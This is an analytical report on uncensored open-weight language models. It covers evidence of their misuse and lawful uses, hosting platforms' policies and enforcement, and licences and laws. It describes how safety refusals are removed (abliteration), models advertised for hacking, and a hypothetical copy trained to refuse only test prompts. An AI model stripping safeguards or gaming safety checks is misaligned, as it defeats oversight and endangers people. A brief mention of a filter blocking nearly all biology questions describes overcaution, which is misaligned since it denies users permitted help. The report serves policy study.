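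NPR's May 2026 article *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes the evidence about altered models as growing but anecdotal. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building in the United States. When someone on a cybercrime forum wanted to get round a model's safeguards to make scam calls, another user recommended software that removes refusals. Several people on X said they used altered models to make pornography.

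The chat-room case rests on one person's claim, and NPR does not connect it to an attack. The forum exchange shows someone asking for help with fraud and getting advice, but not whether any calls took place. The pornography may all have been legal. The better-documented hacking case described earlier, in which one person broke into at least 14 companies with AI assistance, involved Claude and GPT-5.2.

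### Legitimate work

Lawful uses of uncensored models are as hard to measure as crimes committed with them. The evidence that refusals hinder work is stronger for some kinds of work than for others.

**Security testing** has the clearest example. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in because safeguards on American models interfered with the work. But Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 with its own safety training, so Hugging Face needed a model with fewer restrictions, not necessarily one whose refusals had been removed.

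**Content moderation** requires harmful text more directly. Developers who train a filter to recognise threats or racist abuse need examples, which a censored model may refuse to write. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails can help catch bad actors.

Lin and colleagues found at least 11 harmful datasets that uncensored models had generated. Someone could use such a dataset to train a filter that blocks abuse or another model that produces it, so the dataset's existence doesn't show which use its maker intended.

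**Fiction** is probably the most common lawful use, judging by the number of models for role-play and storytelling. Writers of erotica have good reason to look for alternatives to censored models, because the seven open-weight models shown earlier refused or redirected between 53% and 96% of requests for adult sexual content in Reflection AI's test. That test was partly adversarial, so an ordinary writer might get fewer refusals. A less restrictive censored model may be enough for violent scenes in a crime novel.

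**Medicine** is a weaker case. Lin and colleagues suggest that people make uncensored models for medical advice because sensitive questions often trigger refusals. That is plausible, and testers have reported that Claude Fable 5's filters blocked nearly all biology questions. But a tag on a model's page doesn't show that a doctor or patient needed the model. Removing refusals also doesn't improve a model's medical knowledge, and a confident wrong answer about a drug dose can cause unintended harm.

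**Research** on misuse requires models that answer harmful requests. Lin and colleagues compiled the uncensored models' replies from their tests into a question-and-answer dataset for other researchers. OpenAI made harmful copies of gpt-oss to find out what an attacker could achieve. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the American counterterrorism research centre NCITE, told NPR that police might use altered models to simulate terrorist attacks. Not all of these projects need public models. OpenAI kept its copies private, but university researchers often depend on models they can download.

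The developer of one widely used removal program makes a broader objection, to who controls AI. He told NPR that a small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". This objection doesn't depend on how often refusals obstruct anyone's work, but it leaves open how to protect people whom a model's users might harm.

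### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of uncensored models is the harm they add beyond what people could do anyway with search engines, books, jailbroken models or other tools. As an invented example, suppose criminals used uncensored models to write 100 phishing campaigns, and 95 of them would have gone ahead just as successfully with a jailbroken chatbot. The uncensored models would have made a difference to only five. None of the studies above measured the real numbers.

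The result of the test depends on the crime. A fraudster can disguise a request for a phishing email as ordinary business writing, and many censored models will help. The marginal risk per email is therefore probably low, although a private model could still save the fraudster trouble because it never refuses and has no account to close. For explosives, the marginal risk depends on whether the model's instructions are correct and how much they add to what a determined person could find in print or online.

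Uncensored models could make more difference to sexual role-play involving children than to phishing, even though the role-play requires no technical knowledge. A user can't easily hide the nature of such a request from a mainstream provider, which can refuse it, report it or close the account. An uncensored model running on a private computer removes all these obstacles.

Comparing models only by the information they provide can miss part of the risk, because a model can also encourage the user, which a list of search results does not do. Hunter worries most about altered models that cheerfully encourage a violent plan, especially when the user has no one else to talk to. Mainstream chatbots are not a safe baseline, though. NPR reports that people have used them to plan mass violence, and that some parents have accused them of encouraging their children to harm themselves.

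Private models also help criminals keep their services running. Three of the services in *Malla* stopped working when OpenAI retired the Davinci models, while the one built on an uncensored open-weight model was still available in March 2024. A service that used GPT-3.5 was also still available then, which suggests that OpenAI's ability to cut off a service was of limited value when OpenAI did not use it.

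How much risk uncensored models add depends on what other models a hacker could use. In 2023, jailbreaking GPT-3.5 was easy, and the one uncensored open-weight model that *Malla* tested as a paid service wrote worse code, so a hacker had little reason to prefer it. If closed providers get better at stopping jailbreaks while open-weight models become more capable, uncensored copies will add more risk than they did then. Findings from 2023 therefore don't show how much risk they add in late 2026.

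The benefits of uncensored models should also be judged against what other models already offer. A novelist who can get the scene from an ordinary open-weight model gains little from an uncensored one, but a security tester may gain a lot if closed providers won't approve them and other models refuse their requests.

### What availability can and cannot prove

Misuse researchers still have good reasons to track uncensored models as a category. These models need no jailbreak, so investigators have reason to suspect them when looking for the model behind a harmful service. Lin and colleagues found the GitHub projects and forum listings they studied by searching for the names of uncensored models they had already identified. 10a Labs found that one family of uncensored models powers 30% of the GitHub applications it studied, so researchers can learn a lot by following a few models closely.

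The number of models is of limited use for predicting how many people will use them. According to 10a Labs, the number of new GitHub applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated from mid-2025, months before automated abliteration caused a surge in new models. 10a Labs thinks easier installation mattered more than the number of models available. About 110 of the applications connect to the messaging service Telegram, where people can use a model without installing it.

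People who warn about uncensored models often infer danger from availability alone. Stokel-Walker quotes George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, as saying in November 2026 that frontier capability is now available to anyone "regardless of intent, with no guardrails". Kurtz may be right about what people can obtain, but a download count does not show who obtained a model, what they asked, whether the answer worked or whether they could have found that answer elsewhere.

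The lack of traced crimes is weak evidence that uncensored models do little harm, because investigators can usually trace private use only if they find the prompts on a seized computer or an exposed server.

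## What do hosting platforms allow, and can they enforce it?

Outsiders can rarely see what someone does with an uncensored model after downloading it. Hosting platforms deal with the model earlier, while its files, name and description are public. Hugging Face, the largest platform, bans models designed for hacking, but its rules mostly depend on a model's purpose, not whether it refuses requests. It has removed at least one model that broke the hacking ban and left up others that look similar.

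### What Hugging Face bans, labels and leaves open

Hugging Face's current content policy is dated 10 April 2025. The *Hugging Face Content Policy* page on ConductAtlas, an independent archive of companies' terms, records no change to it up to 21 October 2026.

Hugging Face's policy bans sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without a person's consent, other people's private information and material that infringes intellectual property, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. It also bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Hugging Face can remove content, disable access to it, or suspend or close the user's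 account.

Hugging Face's clause on malicious code is hard to apply to a language model. The clause fits a virus hidden in a repository, but a model's weights do nothing until somebody sends a request. If the clause covered every model that can write malware, it would cover most capable programming models, including those from large companies, and Hugging Face evidently doesn't read it that broadly.

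A separate clause could reach much further and, taken literally, rule out most safety-stripped models. Before uploading a model, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. That risk depends on what the model could do, whatever its maker intended, and removing refusals increases it. But ConductAtlas lists the clause as a duty of Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone.

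Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning develops. ConductAtlas notes that this clause sets no criteria or procedure. The company could therefore start removing uncensored models without changing its policy, and uploaders cannot predict whether it will.

Hugging Face keeps some content up with the label "Not For All Audiences". Visitors to a labelled page must click through a warning unless they have turned these warnings off in their settings. The label fits the company's emphasis on consent, which *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) extends to what users see. The label doesn't show whether a model refuses requests, and a hacking model with its safeguards removed might not need it.

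### Lacking refusals and being designed for attacks

Stokel-Walker points out that removing a model's refusals doesn't by itself show that someone designed it for hacking. The developer of one removal program told him that it only "turns a model into an answering machine". Such a model will answer questions about a drug dose, a murder scene or a computer break-in equally readily. The maker of a model designed for attacks has taken a further step, such as training it on examples of hacking, connecting it to hacking software or advertising it for that purpose.

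Lin and colleagues read Hugging Face's policy more strictly and describe uploading uncensored models as a violation. However, their count includes base models that Mistral AI and EleutherAI published themselves, so their reading implies that Hugging Face should have removed some of the most downloaded models on its site. The word "designed" in the hacking ban also supports a narrower reading of the policy.

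A maker's purpose can be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, though. GLM-5.3 can build working browser exploits, and a stripped copy probably can too, however its maker describes it. A small model trained and advertised for hacking could be much less useful to an attacker, yet the policy clearly bans that model and arguably allows the stripped copy of GLM-5.3.

### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face faced a similar problem in June 2022, before people commonly called models "uncensored". Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, trained GPT-J on more than three years of posts from the politics board of the website 4chan, which is notorious for racist abuse. He called the result GPT-4chan and had bots use it to post thousands of messages on the board. Other users did not know that a model had written them.

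At first, Hugging Face left the model up on the condition that its page carry clear warnings, but switched off the feature that let visitors try it in a browser. The company thought researchers could learn something from a model trained on such data. After more criticism, it disabled downloads as well. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment with the bots inappropriate.

Kilcher replied that nobody had shown the model had harmed anyone, and pointed out that it scored better than GPT-J on a test of truthfulness. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning him for releasing the bots. In it, they accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it.

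Hugging Face kept hosting GPT-J, the base model Kilcher started from. Neither GPT-J nor GPT-4chan had safety training, so a lack of refusals can't explain why the company treated them differently. GPT-4chan differed in its training data and in how Kilcher had used the model. Hugging Face's current policy similarly focuses on purpose, but the GPT-4chan case was easier because Kilcher had shown his use of the model publicly, which most people who upload uncensored models don't do.

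### Enforcement

Lin and colleagues found the "Not For All Audiences" label on 1,916 of their 11,598 uncensored models (16.5%). They interpret these as models that Hugging Face had flagged for violating its policy. Hugging Face's description suggests that the label is a content warning, since it tells visitors what to expect and the model remains available. The figure also excludes any models the company had already deleted.

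The 16.5% is better evidence of how inconsistently people use the label. Lin and colleagues classified 3,446 of the models as made for sexual role-play, so even if all the labelled models were among them, more than 1,500 role-play models had no label.

Moderators review and delete content, but Lin and colleagues report that this depends on users flagging it. That works best when somebody has a reason to complain, such as a person whose face appears in an image model. People who download an uncensored language model usually wanted one, so they have little reason to report it.

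A partner company automatically scans models on Hugging Face for malicious code, according to the Australian eSafety Commissioner's page *Hugging Face*. This can protect people from files that would attack their computers, but it doesn't test what a model will write.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name described it as abliterated for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another abliterated version, which users could download after accepting certain conditions. Its maker claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts openly advertised models for offensive hacking, including one model that its makers said they had tested by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed only the first model.

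Abliteration adds no knowledge of hacking. If the maker did nothing else to the deleted model, it may have differed from the surviving one mainly in its name. The platform would then have penalized the advertising but left the capability available on the same account.

The company has also been slow to enforce clearer rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of image models explicitly made to produce pornography of female celebrities, which the policy forbids. The uneven treatment of hacking models may therefore result as much from how little the company checks as from any uncertainty about its rules.

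### Nvidia's purchase

Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion in September 2026, but the purchase has not gone through. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve.

Nvidia does not seem to have changed Hugging Face's content rules. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the platform would keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder" and said that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but he did not mention refusals or removals. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department is asking about competition, including whether Nvidia could use the platform to hurt its rivals.

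The purchase could still affect enforcement later. Nvidia has far more computing power than Hugging Face, which would make it easier to test models in bulk. But removing models could become more awkward, because Nvidia also publishes its own models and rival developers might suspect it of favouring itself.

### Ollama, GitHub, ModelScope and OpenCSG

Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, has its own registry, from which users can download a model with a single command. 10a Labs found that 43% of the GitHub applications in its study mentioned Ollama in their instructions, and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. 10a Labs thinks Ollama's registry is the main reason so many of these applications use a single family of uncensored models. Delisting that family might affect more applications than deleting hundreds of obscure models from Hugging Face, although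 developers could switch to another source.

GitHub mainly hosts software that uses models, and its rule is also based on purpose. GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* bans projects that are designed for, or encourage, using AI to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist content or intimate images of people without their consent. Moderators consider context, including how the developer has configured and marketed the project. An application that connects to an uncensored model for private chat would not break this rule. A hacking tool would not break it either, because the rule covers only those three kinds of content, though other GitHub rules might apply.

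Lin and colleagues found 3,826 uncensored models on five platforms other than Hugging Face. Most were on ModelScope and OpenCSG, which host model files as Hugging Face does. The researchers reported their findings to all five platforms and to Hugging Face.

| Platform | Uncensored models found | Response that Lin and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCSG | 2,473 | Welcomed the findings and promised improvements |
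| ModelScope | 1,670 | None |
| Kaggle | 83 | None |
| John Snow Labs | 78 | None |
| WiseModel | 1 | Welcomed the findings and promised improvements |

The rows add up to 4,305 because models on more than one platform are counted more than once. OpenCSG's promise matters more than WiseModel's because OpenCSG hosted more than half of these listings and WiseModel hosted only one. Neither platform is known to have removed any models as a result of its promise.

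Strict enforcement on one site can also send models to another. Civitai, a site for image models, deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people after changing its rules. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then uploaded many of them to Hugging Face, which hosted about 5,000 such models. That is about a tenth of the number Civitai deleted, so the move may have made many of the models harder to find.

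### Should uncensored models stay up?

People who want platforms to keep uncensored models argue that the models have many lawful uses. According to SUN MEDIA, the developer of the removal program says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. The declared purposes that Lin and colleagues collected don't support the developer's claim, because general uncensored chat and sexual role-play are far more common than anything resembling research. Most of those uses may also be lawful, but that wouldn't show that the demand comes from research.

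Security work is a better example. Hugging Face's staff first tried closed models when they investigated the July 2026 attack on the company. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, Boudier (2026) explains that this failed because the work involved submitting large amounts of real attack material. He advises companies to have an open model ready before they need it. His employer hosts such models, but the investigation did run into this problem. However, the model that staff used instead, GLM-5.2, was not safety-stripped.

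Public models are also easier to study. If makers moved to private channels, researchers and police would know less about what people could obtain.

One argument for platforms removing uncensored models is that hosting makes them easy to obtain. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the result to everyone. He also accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not justify the risks, because nobody can control a model after its release.

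Fasano and colleagues judge that the weak safeguards in GLM-5.3, as Z.ai released it, significantly increase the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors, though they expect defenders to benefit too. A platform that deleted only altered copies of the model would leave the original up.

Removing uncensored models would probably affect casual users the most. Anyone with the hardware to run GLM-5.3 can probably also uncensor it, or hire someone who can. People with only a laptop depend more on finding a ready-made, compressed copy. They include amateur novelists and hobbyists, but also isolated people with violent plans whom a chatbot might encourage. A platform can't remove the copies for only one of these groups.

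Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". He would like researchers to find ways to customise models without either leaving developers in complete control or removing nearly every restriction.

### Four possible rules

A platform that wanted to do more could judge models by their label, measured behaviour or declared purpose, or act against the accounts that make most of the compressed copies. The table shows how each rule would apply to three cases: an ordinary base model, a safety-stripped copy with a neutral name and an uninformative page, and a safety-stripped model whose maker advertises it for testing clients' security with their permission.

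| Rule | Base model | Stripped copy with a neutral name | Security tester's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove models labelled "uncensored" or similar | Stays | Stays | Goes if the page uses such a word |
| Remove models that answer most harmful requests | Depends on the test and threshold | Goes | Probably goes |
| Remove models advertised for harm | Stays | Stays | Depends on how moderators read the page |
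| Act against the main copying accounts | Original stays, some copies may go | Original stays, some copies may go | Original stays, some copies may go |

The easiest rule for a platform to enforce would be one based on labels. In July 2026, ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models that publishers had tagged with words such as "uncensored", and found that people had downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. A moderator could find all of these with a few searches. But publishers would soon stop using the words, and the rule would then catch mostly careless or honest people. It would also remove models that are labelled uncensored but still refuse many requests, and make the remaining uncensored models harder for researchers to find.

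**Measured behaviour** is the only one of the four that identifies the neutrally named copy directly. A platform wouldn't need to test every model, which Lin and colleagues considered impractical, because about 1.5% of Hugging Face's repositories account for nearly all downloads. With around three million models, that would leave 45,000 to test, which 50 computers could finish in about a week at ten minutes per model. Large models would take longer and need expensive hardware, but the platform could save a lot of work by applying a model's result to its compressed copies.

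Deciding what to do with the results is harder. A threshold of 50% compliance would remove at least one of Mistral AI's official chat models and some, but not all, base models. The security tester's model would fail any test that included hacking requests, even if everyone who used it had permission. Makers could also train a copy to refuse the test prompts and nothing else, so the platform would have to keep the prompts secret and change them regularly.

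A rule based on **declared purpose** is closest to Hugging Face's present one. It lets a platform act against someone who advertises ransomware while leaving base models and fiction alone. But only about 4% of the models that Lin and colleagues identified had offensive cybersecurity as a declared purpose, and some of those were probably for authorised testing. Authorised testers normally call their profession "offensive security", so a tester and a criminal may write almost identical descriptions, and the criminal can also leave the description blank.

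**Acting against the main copying accounts** could remove many files quickly, since three accounts made about half of the compressed copies. The share of ordinary models lost with them would vary widely by account. 10a Labs estimates that uncensored models make up 80% of the largest account's output, 74% of the second's and 6% of the third's. The third figure looks too high, because that account's 364 uncensored copies are about 1.4% of its more than 26,000 models. Closing it would delete roughly 70 ordinary models for every uncensored one.

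Moderators could instead tell these accounts to stop copying certain models. The largest account could probably check each request against a list, but someone would first have to use one of the other three rules to decide which models belong on it. Hugging Face would also need to apply the list to its own compression service.

The best option is probably for platforms to remove models based on their declared purpose and label the rest based on their measured behaviour. A platform could delete models advertised for crime and publish compliance rates for the most downloaded of the others, reporting hacking separately from sexual content and politics. It could also require users to accept conditions before downloading the most capable stripped models, as the maker of the surviving GLM-5.3 copy already does. The base model would stay up with an accurate description, and the neutrally named copy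 would no longer look like an ordinary model. The security tester could keep publishing, but might have to explain who the model is for. These measures would not stop a determined criminal, who could lie when accepting the conditions.

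## What do licences and laws say about uncensored models?

A hosting platform's rules apply only on that platform, but a licence covers every copy of a model, and laws can apply to people who never used the platform. Some licences forbid removing a model's safeguards, but the European Union's AI Act and US federal policy do not, at least for models that only write text. Whether the laws closest to covering uncensored models apply mostly depends on a tool's purpose or the amount of computing power used to make it.

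### What licences forbid

A licence sets out what other people may do with a model's weights. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, alter and sell a model if they keep the copyright notice and meet a few similar conditions. Neither has terms about refusals. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, so Perplexity needed no further permission to make R1-1776. The MIT licence also allows someone to remove every refusal from a model released under it and sell access to the result.

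Meta's Llama licences allow most commercial use, but the accompanying policy bans uses such as fraud, malware and the exploitation of children. Since Llama 3.2, the policy has also banned intentionally removing safety measures. Making an abliterated copy can therefore breach Meta's terms even if the maker only wants help with a crime novel. Google's policy for its Gemma models similarly bans bypassing safety filters.

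Other licences prohibit commercial use altogether. Lin and colleagues checked whether the web services they studied respected such terms. They sorted the models behind the 52 services by licence:

| Commercial use under the licence | Uncensored models | Censored models |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 44 | 27 |
| Allowed with conditions | 21 | 36 |
| Forbidden | 25 | 9 |
| Unknown | 10 | 4 |

The study identified 98 uncensored models, although the column adds up to 100. It concludes that services were using 25 of the 98 (25.5%) against the models' terms, and that 25 of the 52 services (48%) used at least one of these models. Only about 12% of the censored models had a non-commercial licence. Hobbyists make many uncensored models and may be less willing to let strangers profit from their work.

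The count of breaches could be too high. About 15 of the 52 services were free, and the study does not report how many of these were among the 25. Some operators had built their own models, and a model's owner can sell access to it regardless of the licence given to others.

However, the researchers counted only breaches of commercial terms, so the total would not include a paid service that used a Llama model to write malware. They also relied on the licence listed for each model, even though someone who alters a Llama model and labels the result "MIT" is still bound by Meta's conditions.

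Breaking a licence is usually a civil matter, not a crime. The rights holder has to find the person responsible, who may be anonymous, and decide that a lawsuit is worthwhile. Whether copyright protects model weights is also unsettled, which could weaken some claims.

### The EU's rule for people who modify models

The AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops one and places it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ calculations, which is typical for a model with a billion parameters. If someone uploads their own model to a hosting platform, the guidelines treat the uploader, not the platform, as the provider.

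The Act doesn't specify when a person who alters somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission says this happens only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced models). Its practical test is whether the alteration used more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

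Someone who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

The one-third rule does not seem to have changed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats it, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of that year's amendments and guidance, mentions no replacement. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

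### Why removing refusals falls far below the threshold

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a study in which about an hour of computing on a consumer graphics card made Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had refused. The table shows how long such a card would have to run to reach the Commission's fixed thresholds, assuming it performs 100 trillion calculations a second.

| | Calculations | Time on one card |
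|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals, as in the study | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1 hour |
| A third of 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² | About 10½ years |
| A third of 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 1,050 years |

The gap is just as large when measured in training text, because computing power is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. Beam learned from 23.8 trillion word fragments, so someone retraining all of Beam's parameters would need almost eight trillion more to reach one third of the computing power used in the original training. A dataset of 10,000 answers, each 500 fragments long, contains only five million. Abliteration and merging require no new training text.

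The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It expects a modification of that size to change a model in ways the original developer could not reasonably foresee. A developer can easily foresee that people will remove a model's refusals, because they do this to most popular open-weight models. On this reasoning, the original developer should include that risk in its assessment.

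A regulator could still argue that a safety-stripped copy meets the underlying test. Computing power is only an indicator, and a copy that helps anyone attack a computer network may pose a significantly different risk from a model that usually refuses. The counterargument is that the copy has no new capabilities. The FAQ also leaves less room for exceptions than the guidelines, because it says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass one third.

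The threshold suits modifications that add knowledge, which usually take a lot of training, but it is a poor way to detect changes in a model's disposition because these can require almost no training.

Even someone who passed the threshold would not necessarily have to restore the refusals. For a model without systemic risk, their main duties would be to document the changes, have a copyright policy and summarise the new training data. An open-source release could exempt them from documenting the changes. A hobbyist might have no duties, because the Act's definition of making a model available requires a commercial activity. The model can still be free under that definition.

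### What the original developer still has to do

The original developer keeps its duties when other people alter its model. For most models, these are technical documentation, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A free and open-source release removes the documentation and representative duties, but not those on copyright and training data.

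To qualify for this exemption, a model needs both published weights and a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute it. The Commission rejects licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users. Llama's licence probably fails because Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate one.

The Commission allows proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. A ban on removing safeguards is harder to reconcile with the exemption, because it limits how people may modify the model as well as how they may use it.

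The Act places extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk, including open-source developers. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties give the EU its best opportunity to influence uncensored models, because they apply before release. A risk assessment would be weak if it ignored how easily people could remove the model's safeguards.

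Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, so many older models that people have uncensored are not yet fully covered.

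### Bans on tools for making abuse images

An EU ban on "nudification" systems began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate sexual material of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small companies.

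A company breaks the ban if it offers a system intended to produce such material, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably produces it without significant technical modification. The second condition doesn't depend on intent, so an image generator with its safeguards removed could be illegal even if its maker advertised it for art.

The ban does not seem to cover models that only write text. The part about adults covers realistic "images, videos, audio or similar material", and Mayer Brown's summary mentions AI-generated images, video and audio but not text. The part about children uses definitions from a 2011 directive, which mainly concern visual depictions and live performances. Most of the role-play services that Lin and colleagues studied included characters for acting out child sexual abuse, but the ban would probably not apply to any that offered only text. A companion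 site that also generated pictures could be covered.

A second EU measure would use criminal law against AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an association of hotlines that handle reports of such material, describes a provisional agreement reached in June 2026. The EU still has to adopt the measure formally, and member states must then write it into national law.

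The UK government proposed a similar offence in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The offence covered making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It also covered tools that make creating such images easier, so it might apply to a language model adapted to write prompts for an image generator. It would not cover an ordinary uncensored text model.

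A text model's output can still be illegal. In England and Wales, for example, it is already an offence to possess written advice on how to sexually abuse children, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### The United States and China

The US government does not require developers to build particular safeguards into their models, according to SUN MEDIA. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework under which major developers have new models checked for safety before release, but it does not cover open-source models. Including them would have had a limited effect on uncensored copies, because people usually make these after the original is public.

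The American start-up that sells access to an altered version of GLM-5.3 therefore breaks no federal rule on safeguards. It could still break other laws, for example by knowingly helping a customer commit a crime.

China comes much closer to requiring refusals. Its 2023 rules require companies to keep public AI services within the state's limits on content, including the political limits described earlier. Under a 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to decline and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. An uncensored model would miss the 95% target unless the company added filters.

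The 2023 rules apply to services for the public in China and exempt organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public, so they do not readily apply to someone who downloads a model and runs it privately. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* states that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on the hosting platform ModelScope, but does not explain how. Lin and colleagues found uncensored models there despite this regulation.

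### Making, sharing and using a model

These rules affect people differently depending on what they do with an uncensored text model.

| Activity | Under the licence | Under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusals | Allowed by MIT, forbidden by newer Llama terms | No provider duties in almost all cases |
| Publishing the altered copy | Usually allowed if the original terms go with it and permit the alteration | No provider duties in almost all cases |
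| Selling access to it | Forbidden by non-commercial licences | Must tell users that they are dealing with AI and mark its output |
| Using it at home | Subject to any use policy | Exempt from users' duties if purely personal |

Under the rules in the third row, a company that runs an uncensored chatbot in the EU must mark its text as machine-generated, in a form that software can detect, but the AI Act does not generally require the chatbot to refuse anything. The exemption for personal use comes from the amended Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The exemption removes only duties under the Act, so fraud and hacking remain crimes whatever software a person uses.

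Responsibility for another person's crime is harder to establish. Criminal law generally requires that the accused knew something of the crime or intended to help. A page that offers a model with "no guardrails" for any purpose is weak evidence of either, while a page that advertises working ransomware is much stronger evidence. If a fraudster writes scam emails with a modified model that was described neutrally, prosecutors have a clear case against the fraudster but probably not against the person who removed the refusals.

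Victims might instead sue for compensation. The Commission's guidelines do not deal with liability, but an EU directive does. It treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect many hobbyists but not a company selling access to an altered model. A victim would still have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which is difficult if the user ran the model privately and kept no record of its output.
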